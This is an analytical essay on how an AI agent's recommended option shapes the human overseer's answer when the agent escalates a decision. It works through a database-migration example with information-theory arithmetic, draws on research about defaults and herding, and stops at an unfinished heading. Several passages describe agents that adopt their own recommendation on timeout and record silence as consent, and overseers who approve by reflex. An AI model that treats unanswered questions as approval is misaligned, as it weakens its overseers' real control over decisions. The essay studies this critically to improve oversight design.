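# How a recommended option changes the human's answer when an AI escalates a decision

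## What an escalation with a recommendation looks like

An escalation is a question or a request for approval that an AI system sends to a human instead of deciding alone. The overseer is the human who answers and has authority over the decision. Escalations are routine for AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps by running commands, editing files or operating websites. Some decisions that come up during a task belong to the person the agent works for. For example, a coding agent may need to know which of two designs its user prefers, or need permission before it deletes a file.

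An AI that escalates a decision often adds a recommendation, which is an option, estimate or verdict that it marks as its preferred answer. An override is an answer from the overseer that differs from the recommendation. A default is the option that takes effect if the overseer does nothing. Designers often make the recommendation the default, but they don't have to.

Singapore's governance framework for AI now asks for escalation in four situations: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits that the user has set (summarised in the Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

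### A running example

Suppose a coding agent is working on an online shop. The shop's database keeps each customer's address in one text field, and a new feature needs street, city and postcode in separate fields. This requires a migration, a script that changes the structure of a database and moves the existing data into the new structure. The agent has written two. Migration A changes everything in one step and takes the shop offline for about ten minutes. Migration B builds the new fields beside the old one, copies the data in small batches and drops the old field a week later. B causes no downtime but leaves more code to maintain. After reading the shop's code, the agent estimates an 80% probability that A is the right choice. The overseer is the developer who runs the shop.

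Should the agent ask at all? DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate*, give a simple rule. Call the cost of the overseer's time c_ℓ and the cost of acting on a wrong answer c_w. The agent should ask whenever its probability of being right falls below

τ* = 1 − c_ℓ / c_w.

If asking the question counts as a loss of 1 and running the wrong migration as a loss of 10, the confidence threshold for acting alone is 0.9. At 80% confidence, acting alone has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the agent asks.

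Models follow this rule loosely. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models and estimated the accuracy at which each would escalate half the time. The figure was 53% for GPT-5-mini and above 90% for four others. How often an agent escalates to its overseer therefore depends heavily on which model runs it.

The rule also assumes that the only downside of asking is the overseer's time, because DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju treat the human's preference as the correct answer. Suppose the developer sees that the agent prefers A and accepts without reading. The 20% chance of the wrong migration remains, with its expected cost of 2, and the developer has also been interrupted, so by this accounting the agent would have done better not to ask. Asking is worthwhile only if the developer's answer can differ from what the agent would have done anyway, and does so in the right cases.

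### Three ways to put the question

The agent could propose a single action by asking, "Run Migration A, yes or no?" This implies a recommendation even without the word "recommended", because the agent picked A over B before asking and presumably thought A was better. Answering "yes" accepts the recommendation, and "no" overrides it. The question also omits the alternative, so a developer who would have preferred B has to think of it herself.

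For a time, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, used a very pure form of escalation with a recommendation. OpenAI's *plan mode*, a change to the agent's planning instructions, added a checkpoint where Codex summarized its plan in three to five bullet points and offered only one option, "Approve". A user who wanted something else had to pick "None of the above" and continue from there.

Other products give the overseer more ways to respond. Bengio and colleagues describe the software framework LangChain, where a reviewer can approve, edit or reject each action, and Amazon's Bedrock Agents, where a human can change an action's details or add context before it runs. Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its coding agent, Claude Code, lists six responses to a permission request. A user can approve, reject, approve with changes, suggest an alternative, send a completely new instruction, or approve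 and have matching requests skip the prompt in future.

The agent could instead describe both migrations and mark one as recommended. The developer reads "A: one step, ten minutes offline (Recommended)" and below it "B: gradual, no downtime, more code". She can compare the two, and she can reject the recommendation without having to think of an alternative herself. She also knows which one the agent recommends before she has formed her own view.

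The agent could also ask an open question without suggesting an answer: "How should the address data move to the new fields, and what has to keep working in the meantime?" Answering this takes the most effort from the developer. She may not know that there are two sensible ways to do it, and she may write something vague that the agent then has to interpret. But her answer can't be a copy of the agent's preference, because she hasn't seen either migration or which one the agent recommends.

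### The question tools in Codex and Claude Code

The second form has become common in coding agents, and Codex's instructions for it are public. *Feat: request user input tool*, a change Rao made to Codex's open-source code on 19 January 2026, gave the model a tool for asking the user questions in the middle of a task. The tool takes one to three questions, each with a header of at most twelve characters and a single sentence of text. A question may also have two or three mutually exclusive options, each with a label of one to five words and one short sentence on its consequences. Rao instructs the model: "Put the recommended option first and suffix its label with '(Recommended)'." If the question is free-form, the model is to give no options.

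The reply form is even shorter. It contains the option the user selected and any text they typed, but has no place to record whether they weighed the options or took the top one at a glance.

An early version of OpenAI's *Plan prompt* for Codex included an example close to the running one. The sample question, removed in a later rewrite, was "Enable the database migration in this release?" The first answer was "Yes (Recommended)", with the explanation that the migration would ship with this rollout. The second was "No", which would defer it to a later release. The explanations describe what each option means but give no reason to prefer it, so the user would have seen which option the agent recommended but not why. The same version asked for a recommended default that matched the user's "apparent goals", so the recommendation was partly the agent's guess about what the user wanted.

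Codex has since changed. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a test version from September 2026 in which the agent keeps working while its questions wait. The model can attach suggested answers. The user presses a digit to pick one, types a different answer under "Other", or skips the question, in which case the agent gets no reply to it. Vaughan mentions no rule about marking one of the suggestions as recommended, so it is unclear whether the January instruction is still in force.

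Anthropic's guide describes a similar tool, AskUserQuestion, which lets Claude ask one to four questions at a time, each with two to four options. The guide recommends that developers add an "Other" choice for free text. Its walk-through covers how to number the options, accept typed answers and return them to Claude, but has no step for marking a preferred option. Users do see recommendations, though. Builder Methods' *Clarifying Questions (AskUserQuestion tool) in Claude Code*, a third-party tutorial, describes multiple-choice questions that come with recommendations and an explanation under each option. So the practice looks much the same in both products, but the explicit rule comes from OpenAI's code.

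### When nobody answers

The early Codex planning instructions also required the agent to go ahead with its recommended option if the user did not answer a question about preferences. The finished plan had to list that choice as an assumption. OpenAI's revised *plan prompt* kept this rule. It makes the recommendation the default, and people tend to stay with defaults, but the plan at least records that the user did not make the choice.

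Codex's separate instructions for carrying out a task went further. They told the agent to make a sensible assumption instead of asking questions, state it briefly at the end and carry on. OpenAI's *Collaboration Style* (2026) adds: "If the user does not react to a proposed suggestion, consider it accepted." This treats an assumption that nobody objected to as if somebody had chosen it.

A timer can have the same effect. Mercer (2026) reports in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions* that a question from Codex can have a time limit, after which the program displaying the question may settle it without the user. At the end of July 2026, users were still asking OpenAI for a setting to turn this off.

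Claude Code did something similar for a while. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) describes taking a few seconds to think about a question and looking back to find that the agent had chosen an answer and started work. This happened three times in one day because of a 60-second limit. According to Anthropic's release notes from the same month, questions no longer continue on their own unless the user opts in. If the user does, Claude Code adopts whichever option is pre-selected after one, five or ten minutes without any interaction (Tsukuboshi, 2026, *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*). In November, Anthropic (2026) tightened this again for sessions that run inside other software, and Claude Code now refuses an answer from the surrounding program if that program sets an undocumented time limit.

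In permission requests, by contrast, the agent usually recommends running a command and the default is not to run it. In Anthropic's guide, a request can stay pending indefinitely, and the sample program treats anything other than a typed "y" as a refusal. A setting that Anthropic added in November 2026 denies such requests outright and lets the agent continue without the action. Approval takes at least a keystroke, so an overseer's absence doesn't count as consent. Overseers can still approve without paying attention, and Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies themselves describe users who grow used to the prompts and approve them without scrutiny.

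### Why designers add a recommendation

The most obvious reason to recommend an option is speed. In its instructions for carrying out tasks, OpenAI reminds the model that the user is waiting and tells it to suggest a sensible choice instead of asking an open-ended question, and to make suggestions easy to accept or override. A developer who agrees with the agent can answer the migration question in a second, while an open question might take her ten minutes.

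A recommendation also passes on work the agent has already done. The early Codex planning instructions required at least two targeted searches of the project before the agent could ask about a fact. If it still needed to ask, it had to list the candidates it had found and recommend one. In the example, the agent has just read every part of the shop's code that handles an address, and the developer may not have opened those files for months. Without a recommendation, she would have to redo some of that reading or answer without it.

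Tsukuboshi makes a common complaint that when a question appears after the user has stepped away, work stops until they come back. A recommendation that takes effect automatically prevents this delay, but it lets the agent answer its own question. The newer Codex design avoids most of the delay while still leaving the answer to the user, because the agent does other work while the question stays open. But if all the remaining work depends on the new address fields, the agent has to wait or guess.

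These are good reasons, and in the example the recommendation is right four times out of five. But a developer who always accepted it would get the right migration exactly as often as if the agent had acted on it without asking.

### The two jobs of an answer

The developer's answer to an escalation decides which of the two migrations runs. It can also give the system information it did not have. Suppose a delivery company's software reads the old address field every night, under an arrangement that appears nowhere in the shop's code. Migration A would break the deliveries that same evening, while migration B would leave a week to warn the company. The developer knows this, but the agent has no way to find it out.

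OpenAI's planning instructions draw a similar distinction between two kinds of things the agent doesn't know. The agent should look for discoverable facts about the project before it asks, and should ask early about preferences and trade-offs, which it can't discover. This is sensible, but oddly, the same instructions tell the agent to attach a recommended default to every question about preferences. The recommendations therefore appear on just those questions where the agent can't look up the answer and the overseer's own knowledge is worth most. In defence of this, the agent often has decent evidence of what its user wants, from the original request and the rest of the conversation. But it still has to infer what the user could tell it directly.

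The developer's reply can settle the case correctly without teaching the agent anything. This happens if she accepts A without reading and no delivery company is involved. If she checks first, remembers that no outside software uses the field and then accepts A, the agent receives exactly the same reply, even though she now has a reason for it. An override with a reason attached both settles the case and teaches the agent something. Anthropic's guide says that a user who rejects an action can explain why, and that Claude sees the message and may adjust its approach.

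The second job matters most when an answer applies to more than the current request. With "approve and remember", one reply decides every later request that matches it. If the developer approved the first request by reflex, the agent's guess also decides the later ones, and the settings show it as a rule the developer chose.

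## How much an answer tells us once a recommendation is shown

When the developer approves Migration A, the agent gains some reason to think that A is right. How strong a reason depends on how often she would have approved it anyway. A small model with three numbers makes this exact:

- p is the probability that the recommendation is right.
- q is the probability that the overseer's own judgement is correct.
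- α is the automatic approval rate, the share of cases in which she accepts the recommendation without forming a judgement.

There are only two options, so overriding the recommendation means choosing the other one. The model also assumes that q is the same whether the recommendation is right or wrong, and that automatic approvals are spread randomly across cases. Either assumption could be wrong, but they simplify the arithmetic.

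Suppose the recommendation is right. The overseer can approve it automatically, with probability α, or she can form a judgement and get it right, with probability (1−α)q. Now suppose it is wrong. She still approves automatically with probability α, and otherwise she approves only if she judges the case and makes a mistake, with probability (1−α)(1−q). The likelihood ratio of an approval is the first total divided by the second:

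[α + (1−α)q] / [α + (1−α)(1−q)].

A person overrides a recommendation only after judging it. The probability of an override is (1−α)(1−q) if the recommendation is right and (1−α)q if it is wrong. The factor (1−α) cancels, which leaves a likelihood ratio of q/(1−q) in favour of "wrong". Automatic approval therefore makes overrides rarer but does not weaken the evidence each one provides.

An answer's likelihood ratio multiplies the odds that the recommendation is correct. A recommendation with p = 0.6 starts at odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. If q = 0.8 and the overseer judges every case, an approval has a ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises the odds to 6, a probability of 86%. If she approves half the cases automatically, the ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and the probability rises to 69%. Either way, an override lowers the probability from 60% to 27%.

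After an approval, an agent that assumes the human thought through every approval would therefore be 86% confident that it is right, when it should be 69% confident.

### The loss in bits

Approvals and overrides arrive at different rates, so it helps to have one number for the whole exchange. Mutual information is the average amount by which an answer reduces uncertainty about whether the recommendation is right. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a probability x, the uncertainty is

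H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1−x) log₂(1−x).

At p = 0.6 this is 0.97 bits. If the overseer judges every case, 56% of her answers are approvals, which leave 0.59 bits of uncertainty, and 44% are overrides, which leave 0.85. The average is 0.70, so her answer carries about 0.27 bits. The same calculation at other values of α gives:

| α | Likelihood ratio of an approval | Probability the recommendation is right after an approval | Share of answers that are overrides | Mutual information (bits) |
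|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 86% | 44% | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 2.1 | 76% | 33% | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 69% | 22% | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 62% | 4% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 0% | 0 |

Approving half the cases automatically removes two thirds of the information, because it makes overrides rarer and approvals weaker at the same time.

Mutual information can also measure how much a signal helps someone make a decision. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value of a signal as the most it can reduce a decision maker's expected loss. If her task is to state a probability, and her loss is the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome, that value equals the mutual information.

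The right migration runs with probability αp + (1−α)q, which can rise or fall as the overseer's answers become less informative. At p = 0.6 and q = 0.8, raising α from 0 to 0.5 cuts this probability from 80% to 70%, so both the decisions and the information get worse. But if the recommendation is right 90% of the time, an overseer who approves everything gets 90% of decisions right, compared with 80% if she relies on her own judgement alone. Her answers then carry no information, but the shop is better off, at least on that day's decision.

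### A careful overseer can do the same

Even an overseer who studies every case and reasons perfectly can give answers that carry no information, so replacing automatic approval with careful review does not guarantee informative answers.

Suppose the developer knows that the agent's recommendations are right 90% of the time, and the agent recommends migration A. She examines both migrations and concludes that B is better. Her own conclusions are right 80% of the time. The recommendation puts the odds for A at 9 to 1, and her conclusion divides them by 4, leaving 2.25 to 1, or a 69% probability. She should therefore approve A against her own judgement. She would also have approved A if she had concluded that it was better. Since she approves A whichever migration she privately prefers, the likelihood ratio of her approval is 1. Her private conclusion would have given the agent about 0.10 bits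 of information, none of which her approval conveys.

Now suppose she knows that the recommendations are right only 60% of the time. The odds for A start at 1.5, and a verdict for B lowers them to 0.375, a probability of 27%, so she overrides. If her verdict is for A, she approves. Her answer now always matches her own judgement, and the agent receives the full 0.27 bits. If the two mistakes are equally bad, a rational overseer ignores her own judgement when p is greater than q and follows it when p is smaller.

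*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people who choose between two restaurants one at a time, seeing the choices made before theirs. Everyone starts with a 51% belief that restaurant A is better, and each person also has a private signal, all of equal quality. Ninety-nine of the signals favour B, but the person whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's signal cancels out the first person's, so she relies on the initial 51% belief and also goes to A. She would have done so with either signal, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same problem. All 100 end up at A, though their combined signals make it practically certain that B is better.

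Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, named this phenomenon an informational cascade, in which a person's action does not depend on her private information, and so "actions convey no information about private signals". In one of their results, which closely fits escalations, the second person copies the first if the first has slightly better information than the others. If the first person's information is slightly worse, the second person decides for herself, and everyone after her is better off.

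An AI that shows its recommendation is in the position of the first person. Take an overseer with q = 0.8. Beside an AI that is right 79% of the time, she follows her own judgement, and her answers carry about 0.19 bits. If the AI improves to 81%, she always follows it, and they carry zero. The share of correct decisions has gone up by one percentage point. (The agent in the running example, at 80%, would leave her exactly indifferent. Banerjee assumes that people follow their own signal in a tie.)

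She was right to defer on a single decision, but deferring causes a problem when several answers are combined. Suppose three developers see the same 90% recommendation for A, and two of them privately favour B while the third has no view. Two independent verdicts for B would lower the odds for A from 9 to 9/16, a probability of 36%, so B is the better choice. But each developer, considering only the recommendation and her own view, still finds A more likely to be right and approves it, so the agent counts three approvals for A.

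All this depends on what the overseer believes about the AI, and she may be wrong. If her own judgement is right 80% of the time and she believes the AI's recommendations are right 90% of the time, she will follow them. If they are really right only 60% of the time, she will get 60% of decisions right instead of 80%.

How much an approval tells us also depends on how much it records. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their setting with one in which people can see earlier signals as well as earlier actions. When signals are visible, a person who acts against her own signal still reveals it to others, and enough contrary signals eventually change what people do. The developer could similarly approve A with the note "I'd have picked B", but a click on the first option alone would not record that preference.

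### Counting the same evidence twice

So far the overseer has had evidence of her own, but often she and the AI have read the same things. Suppose the agent recommends A because of a comment in the shop's code saying that no outside software uses the address field. The developer wrote that comment two years ago and still remembers it. She feels that the recommendation confirms her view, but she and the agent are both relying on the same comment.

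Economists call this mistake correlation neglect: treating two signals as independent when they share evidence. Suppose the comment has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of A, and she also vaguely remembers a delivery company reading the field, which has a ratio of 6 against A. Starting from even odds, the two together give odds of 4/6 for A, so without the agent she would correctly choose B. If she counts the comment once from memory and again through the agent, she gets odds of 16/6 and approves A. The recommendation has made her decision worse even though the evidence behind it was sound.

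The agent can make the same mistake when it reads her answer. If she relies on the same source as the agent, she will agree with the agent whether the source is correct or out of date. In the formula this is equivalent to automatic approval, so even a developer who thinks about every case has an effective α of 0.5 if she relies on the agent's comment in half of them.

Amin and colleagues use a medical example to show how much the independence of a second opinion can matter. A disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, while two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If the doctor's flag merely repeats the AI's, the probability stays at 6.5%, and anyone who mistakes the repetition for confirmation will greatly overestimate it.

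Their general result concerns a person estimating an unknown quantity. They measure the strength of each source by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error, and they write τ₀ for the precision of the starting belief, τ_H for the human's own evidence and τ_A for the AI's. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has. If she neglects the overlap completely, her expected squared error with the AI's help is

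1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

Without the AI, her expected error is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H). The AI raises it whenever λ is above one half and τ_A is below (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1). Suppose τ₀ and τ_H are 1, τ_A is 0.5 and λ is 0.8. Her expected error then rises from 0.500 alone to 0.528 with the AI. If she had allowed for the overlap, it would have fallen to 0.493, so the AI's signal did contain useful information. With this much overlap, the AI raises her error whenever its precision is below 1.2, even if it is slightly more precise than she is.

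*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to yes/no decisions and adds trust, the factor by which the person scales the AI's evidence up or down. If she ignores overlap, a weak AI lowers her accuracy once the overlap exceeds one minus half her trust. At full trust and 90% overlap, any AI with less than 80% of her capability lowers her accuracy. Among the weakest of these AIs, a little more capability lowers it further, because it gives her more evidence to count twice. Distrust protects her here by shrinking the part she double-counts, though it doesn't correct the mistake.

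To see how often this happens in practice, Kong and colleagues looked at ChatBench, an experiment in which crowdworkers answered exam questions alone and then again after seeing a response from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, both old models now. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. The workers gave the AI's evidence only about 29% of the weight it deserved, and the data ruled out complete neglect of the overlap. The overlap was small, about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. At that level of trust, a weak AI could lower the accuracy of a worker who ignored the overlap completely only if the overlap exceeded 85%. So these workers lost accuracy mainly by giving the AI's evidence too little weight. GPT-4o alone was 88% accurate, compared with 85% for the workers who had its help.

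Professional radiologists came closer to the theory. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 of them read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The predictions helped when the AI was very confident and did harm when it was uncertain. In the behavioural model that best fits the data, the radiologists made two errors. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting the AI could, by itself, only have made it less helpful, while treating its prediction as independent can make it harmful.

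The clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve the diagnoses. An overseer is most useful when she knows something the AI doesn't, such as how the delivery company uses the address field.

### Knowledge that never changes the decision

Even when a person knows something the AI doesn't, their answer may not improve the decision. For example, when the careful developer faced a 90% recommendation for A, her verdict for B lowered the probability of A to 69%, but A was still more likely than B, so the same migration ran.

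Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, turn this into a measure they call boundary regret. They start with the action that is best on the AI's beliefs alone, then measure how much worse it is than the best action once the human's knowledge is added. If it is still the best, the boundary regret is zero. They proved that the value of consulting the human for that decision equals the average boundary regret over everything she might report.

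The severity of each mistake matters as much as her knowledge does. Suppose that running A wrongly causes a loss of 4, because deliveries break the same evening, while running B wrongly causes a loss of 1, for some unnecessary code. A is now worth running only if the probability that it is right is above 80%. The agent's 90% still favours A, with an expected loss of 0.40. But a verdict for B lowers the probability to 69%, so a rational developer overrides the recommendation. Consulting her therefore reduces the expected loss to 0.26, even though her expertise hasn't changed.

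The change in costs also ends the cascade. A rational overseer always approves when no conclusion she could reach would change the best action, so her answer neither improves the decision nor gives the agent any information. Once at least one possible conclusion would change the action, her answers vary and the agent can learn from them.

Shah and colleagues tested the distinction on chest X-rays, using an AI classifier, five radiologists and five conditions, giving 25 radiologist-condition pairs. The radiologists knew a good deal that the classifier did not. When false alarms and missed cases counted equally, the readings that improved the prediction most also tended to improve the decision most. The correlation within each pair was positive in all 25 and averaged 0.48. Shah and colleagues then made a false alarm count five times as much as a missed case, so treatment required a probability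 above five sixths. The classifier rarely gave probabilities near that threshold. In 18 of the 25 pairs, the radiologist's reading had no estimated decision value in any case. Even among the cases where radiologist and classifier disagreed most, the reading had no estimated decision value in 97%.

This is a strong argument against an agent escalating whenever the human might know more. But the calculation covers one decision, with a fixed set of options and fixed costs. It leaves out what the agent could learn for the next migration. If the agent hears about a developer's doubt, that doubt may well change a later choice even if it doesn't change the current one.

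### Where the simple model fails

People don't skip checks at random, and which ones they skip matters a great deal. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard, and the overseer gets 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones right, so her average is still 80%. The recommendation is right 60% of the time in both halves, and she approves half of all cases automatically, so α is 0.5 as before.

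If she skips the hard cases and judges the easy ones, her answers carry 0.23 bits, nearly as much as if she had judged everything, and an override has a likelihood ratio of 19. If she skips the easy cases and puts her effort into the hard ones, her answers carry 0.02 bits and an override has a likelihood ratio of less than 2. The simple model gives 0.09 bits and a ratio of 4 for both. 78% of decisions are correct when she skips the hard cases, compared with 63% when she skips the easy ones.

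There is some reason to expect people to adopt a recommendation mainly when they are unsure of their own answer. *Barriers to AI Adoption*, a 2025 paper on image concerns at work, describes a worker who takes the AI's answer when her confidence in her own falls below a cutoff. If she cares only about accuracy, this is the best rule, and it replaces her judgement where it is least reliable. If her employer penalises visible reliance on the AI, she lowers the cutoff and keeps some of her own answers even when the AI's are more likely to be right. The agent then receives more overrides, but the extra ones come from cases where she was unsure. The rule also requires her to form her own answer first, and an overseer who approves at a glance may not know which cases she would have found easy.

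A recommendation can also change how much evidence she demands. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI that recommends an answer with AI that helps people examine hypotheses. Recommendations made people more willing to accept answers, but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. An overseer like this looks at every case but gives the AI the benefit of the doubt. Suppose her evidence follows a bell curve and would make her right 80% of the time with a neutral standard. If she relaxes the standard until she approves about 77% of recommendations, her answers carry about 0.21 bits, and an override has a ratio of about 11 because she overrides only on strong evidence. Someone who approves half her cases automatically has almost the same approval rate, 78%, but her answers carry less than half as much information. We can't distinguish these two people by approval rate alone,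 which is one reason α is hard to estimate from real answers.

Finally, q can depend on the recommendation. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which people weighed the effort of checking an AI's answer against the ease of accepting it. On this view, an overseer chooses α and q afresh after seeing the advice.

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a rational decision maker who receives advice, decides how much further information to pay for, and then acts. If the world can be in only two states, such as "A is right" and "B is right", advice never lowers the expected quality of her final decision, whatever the options and payoffs, but with three states it can.

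In their example, 30% of patients have a mild condition that treatment helps a little (worth 1), 60% have one that treatment makes worse (−3), and 10% have a severe one that treatment helps a lot (3). Without AI, the doctor pays for tests, and her decisions are worth an average of 0.364 per patient. When an AI identifies every severe case perfectly, she treats those patients at once. The possible gain from finding the mild cases no longer justifies the cost of testing, so she neither tests nor treats anyone else. Her decisions are now worth 0.300, a fall of 17.6%, even though the advice was flawless and she responded to it sensibly. She is still better off, because she saved more on testing than she lost in decision quality.

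The guarantee for two states covers the quality of the decision, but not how much the AI learns from the answer. A developer choosing between A and B may rationally stop checking once she sees a strong recommendation. Her decision is then no worse on average than it would have been without the recommendation, but the AI learns nothing from her approval.

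## Why people keep the marked option

Research on defaults gives some idea of where the automatic approval rate α comes from. People tend to keep an option that someone else has selected in advance, which economists and psychologists call the default effect.

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, describe three possible reasons people keep a default. Keeping it takes less effort than changing it. People may also read it as advice from whoever designed the choice (endorsement). And they may feel that they already own it (endowment), so they judge every alternative by what they would lose in switching.

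All of these could affect the developer. Suppose the agent has written Migration A into its plan and will run it unless she objects. Accepting takes no work, and she may check only whether A looks acceptable, without comparing it with B. She may also assume that the agent had a good reason for picking A. Because A is already in the plan, B's extra code looks like a loss and its lack of downtime like a gain. People tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. This tendency, called loss aversion, favours A here but would have favoured B if B had been in the plan instead.

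Of these reasons, only endorsement is related to which migration is right. Following a reliable agent's advice is sensible, even if the agent then learns nothing new from the approval. Effort and loss aversion would lead people to keep A even if the agent had picked it at random.

### Retirement savings and organ donation

Much of the interest in defaults goes back to a change at one American company, which Madrian and Shea (2001) studied in *The Power of Suggestion*. At first, new employees had to sign up for the company's 401(k), a retirement account into which employees pay part of their salary. Later the company enrolled them automatically unless they opted out, at a contribution rate and in a fund it had chosen.

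Participation among new employees more than doubled, according to Chicago Booth's research summary *Savings in America*. Many employees also kept the company's default contribution rate and fund, and often missed part of their employer's matching payment. Madrian and Shea attributed this to inertia and to employees treating the default as investment advice.

The effect shrinks with time. A graph in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows that, among workers hired before automatic enrolment began, about 25% had joined the plan after one month and about 80% after 20 months. For many people, then, the default only brought forward a decision they would have made anyway.

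In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) measured the longer-term effect of automatic saving policies at nine firms. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the policies began with 55,937 hired in the year before. Behaviour in the first year suggested that the policies would raise saving by 2.6% of income. But employees who had to sign up for themselves caught up over time, many people changed jobs, and those who left a firm withdrew 42% of their balances in cash. After accounting for these factors, the gain was 0.6% of income.

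Some firms also raised each employee's contribution every year unless the employee refused. Earlier research had estimated that about 85% of employees accepted this default. Choi and colleagues found that, across 21 firms, 43% accepted the first increase and only 29% accepted the third.

Savers can revisit their decision for years, but the developer decides on the migration once, perhaps in a few seconds, and can't easily reverse it after the old address field is gone. So the large early effect is probably the better guide to escalations. Four experiments in *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021), one with a nationally representative sample, support this. The default's advantage grew when people had little time to decide, and was trivial or absent when they had longer.

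In the other classic study, *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked people in an online experiment whether they would be organ donors. Some started as non-donors and could opt in, some started as donors and could opt out, and some had to choose with nothing selected. The shares who agreed to donate were 42%, 82% and 79%, respectively, according to *In the Literature* (2005), a summary in a medical ethics journal. Changing the answer took one mouse click, so effort explains little of the gap.

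These figures allow a rough estimate of α. Suppose that 79% of people agree to donate when they have to decide, and that a share α keeps "not a donor" without thinking. Then (1−α) × 79% = 42%, which makes α about 0.47. With the same α, 89% should have agreed when donation was the default, but only 82% did. The sample was small, so the gap may be due to chance. People may also accept "do nothing" more readily than giving away their organs. In that case α depends on what the default is, and an estimate from one question may not hold for another.

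Johnson and Goldstein's comparison of countries, which is better known than their experiment, shows recorded consent above 90% in most opt-out countries and far lower in opt-in ones. Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, complains that even eminent researchers misread the graph of these rates, and quotes one who took it to show how many people are willing to donate. In an opt-out country, the figure counts everyone who has not objected, including people who have never thought about it. Johnson and Goldstein themselves write of "apparent agreement" in a later paper, *Defaults and Donation Decisions* (2004). The number of transplants depends on many other things, and *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) stresses investment in the hospitals and staff who recover the organs. An AI agent that proceeds when nobody answers, and then records approval, is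 also counting silence as consent.

### How large is the effect?

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets, with 73,675 participants in total, that compared opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or by 27 percentage points in the studies with a yes/no choice. The effect varied widely. It was significantly positive in 46 datasets, not significant in ten and significantly negative in two.

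To find out why, two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design would trigger each of the three causes. Defaults worked better in studies that scored high on endorsement or endowment, but the effort score made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence against effort, because the coders had to guess what participants felt and few of the studies made opting out hard. Real institutions sometimes make it hard, as Chile did when it replaced a tick-box for refusing organ donation with a notarised statement.

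A bigger worry is publication bias. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so an average of published results can be much too high. Researchers have disputed how much this bias inflates the measured effect of nudges in general, which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effect sizes from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with a method that averages over several models of publication bias, and their estimate was 0.04. Another team, led by Szászi, estimated −0.01.

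Defaults are among what Mertens and colleagues called "structure" nudges, the group that did best in the reanalysis. The group's average effect fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with an uncertainty range from 0 to 0.43, and the data were about equally likely with or without an average effect. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average was 0.23 and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one. The average for nudges that only provide information fell from 0.25 to zero, with strong evidence against an average effect.

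Critics objected that an average over such different interventions means little. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues agreed that the variation is important, and they had already said in their original comment that some nudges might work. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) also disputes the reanalyses' assumption that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. Because 91% of the estimates in the data are positive, a symmetric curve centred near zero implies many negative effects that nobody published. A lopsided curve fits the data equally well, with most nudges doing almost nothing, a few doing a lot, and hardly any backfiring.

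This is a fair objection to reading "zero on average" as "nudges don't work". Replication Index's headline figures are less persuasive. It estimates that truly positive effects still average 0.26 or 0.44 after correction, depending on the model. But the positive half of any bell curve centred on zero has a positive average, so these figures show that effects vary but don't establish whether the next nudge will work. Results for particular fields remain discouraging. After the same kind of correction, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reported *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*.

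For defaults, Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that publication bias had inflated their average, although they warn that their tests are unreliable when results vary so much. The retirement studies also compare whole cohorts of employees, and the early jump in participation is too large to dismiss. Defaults clearly can change what people choose, but a designer can't predict from the average how much a particular default will change a particular answer.

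### From defaults to labels

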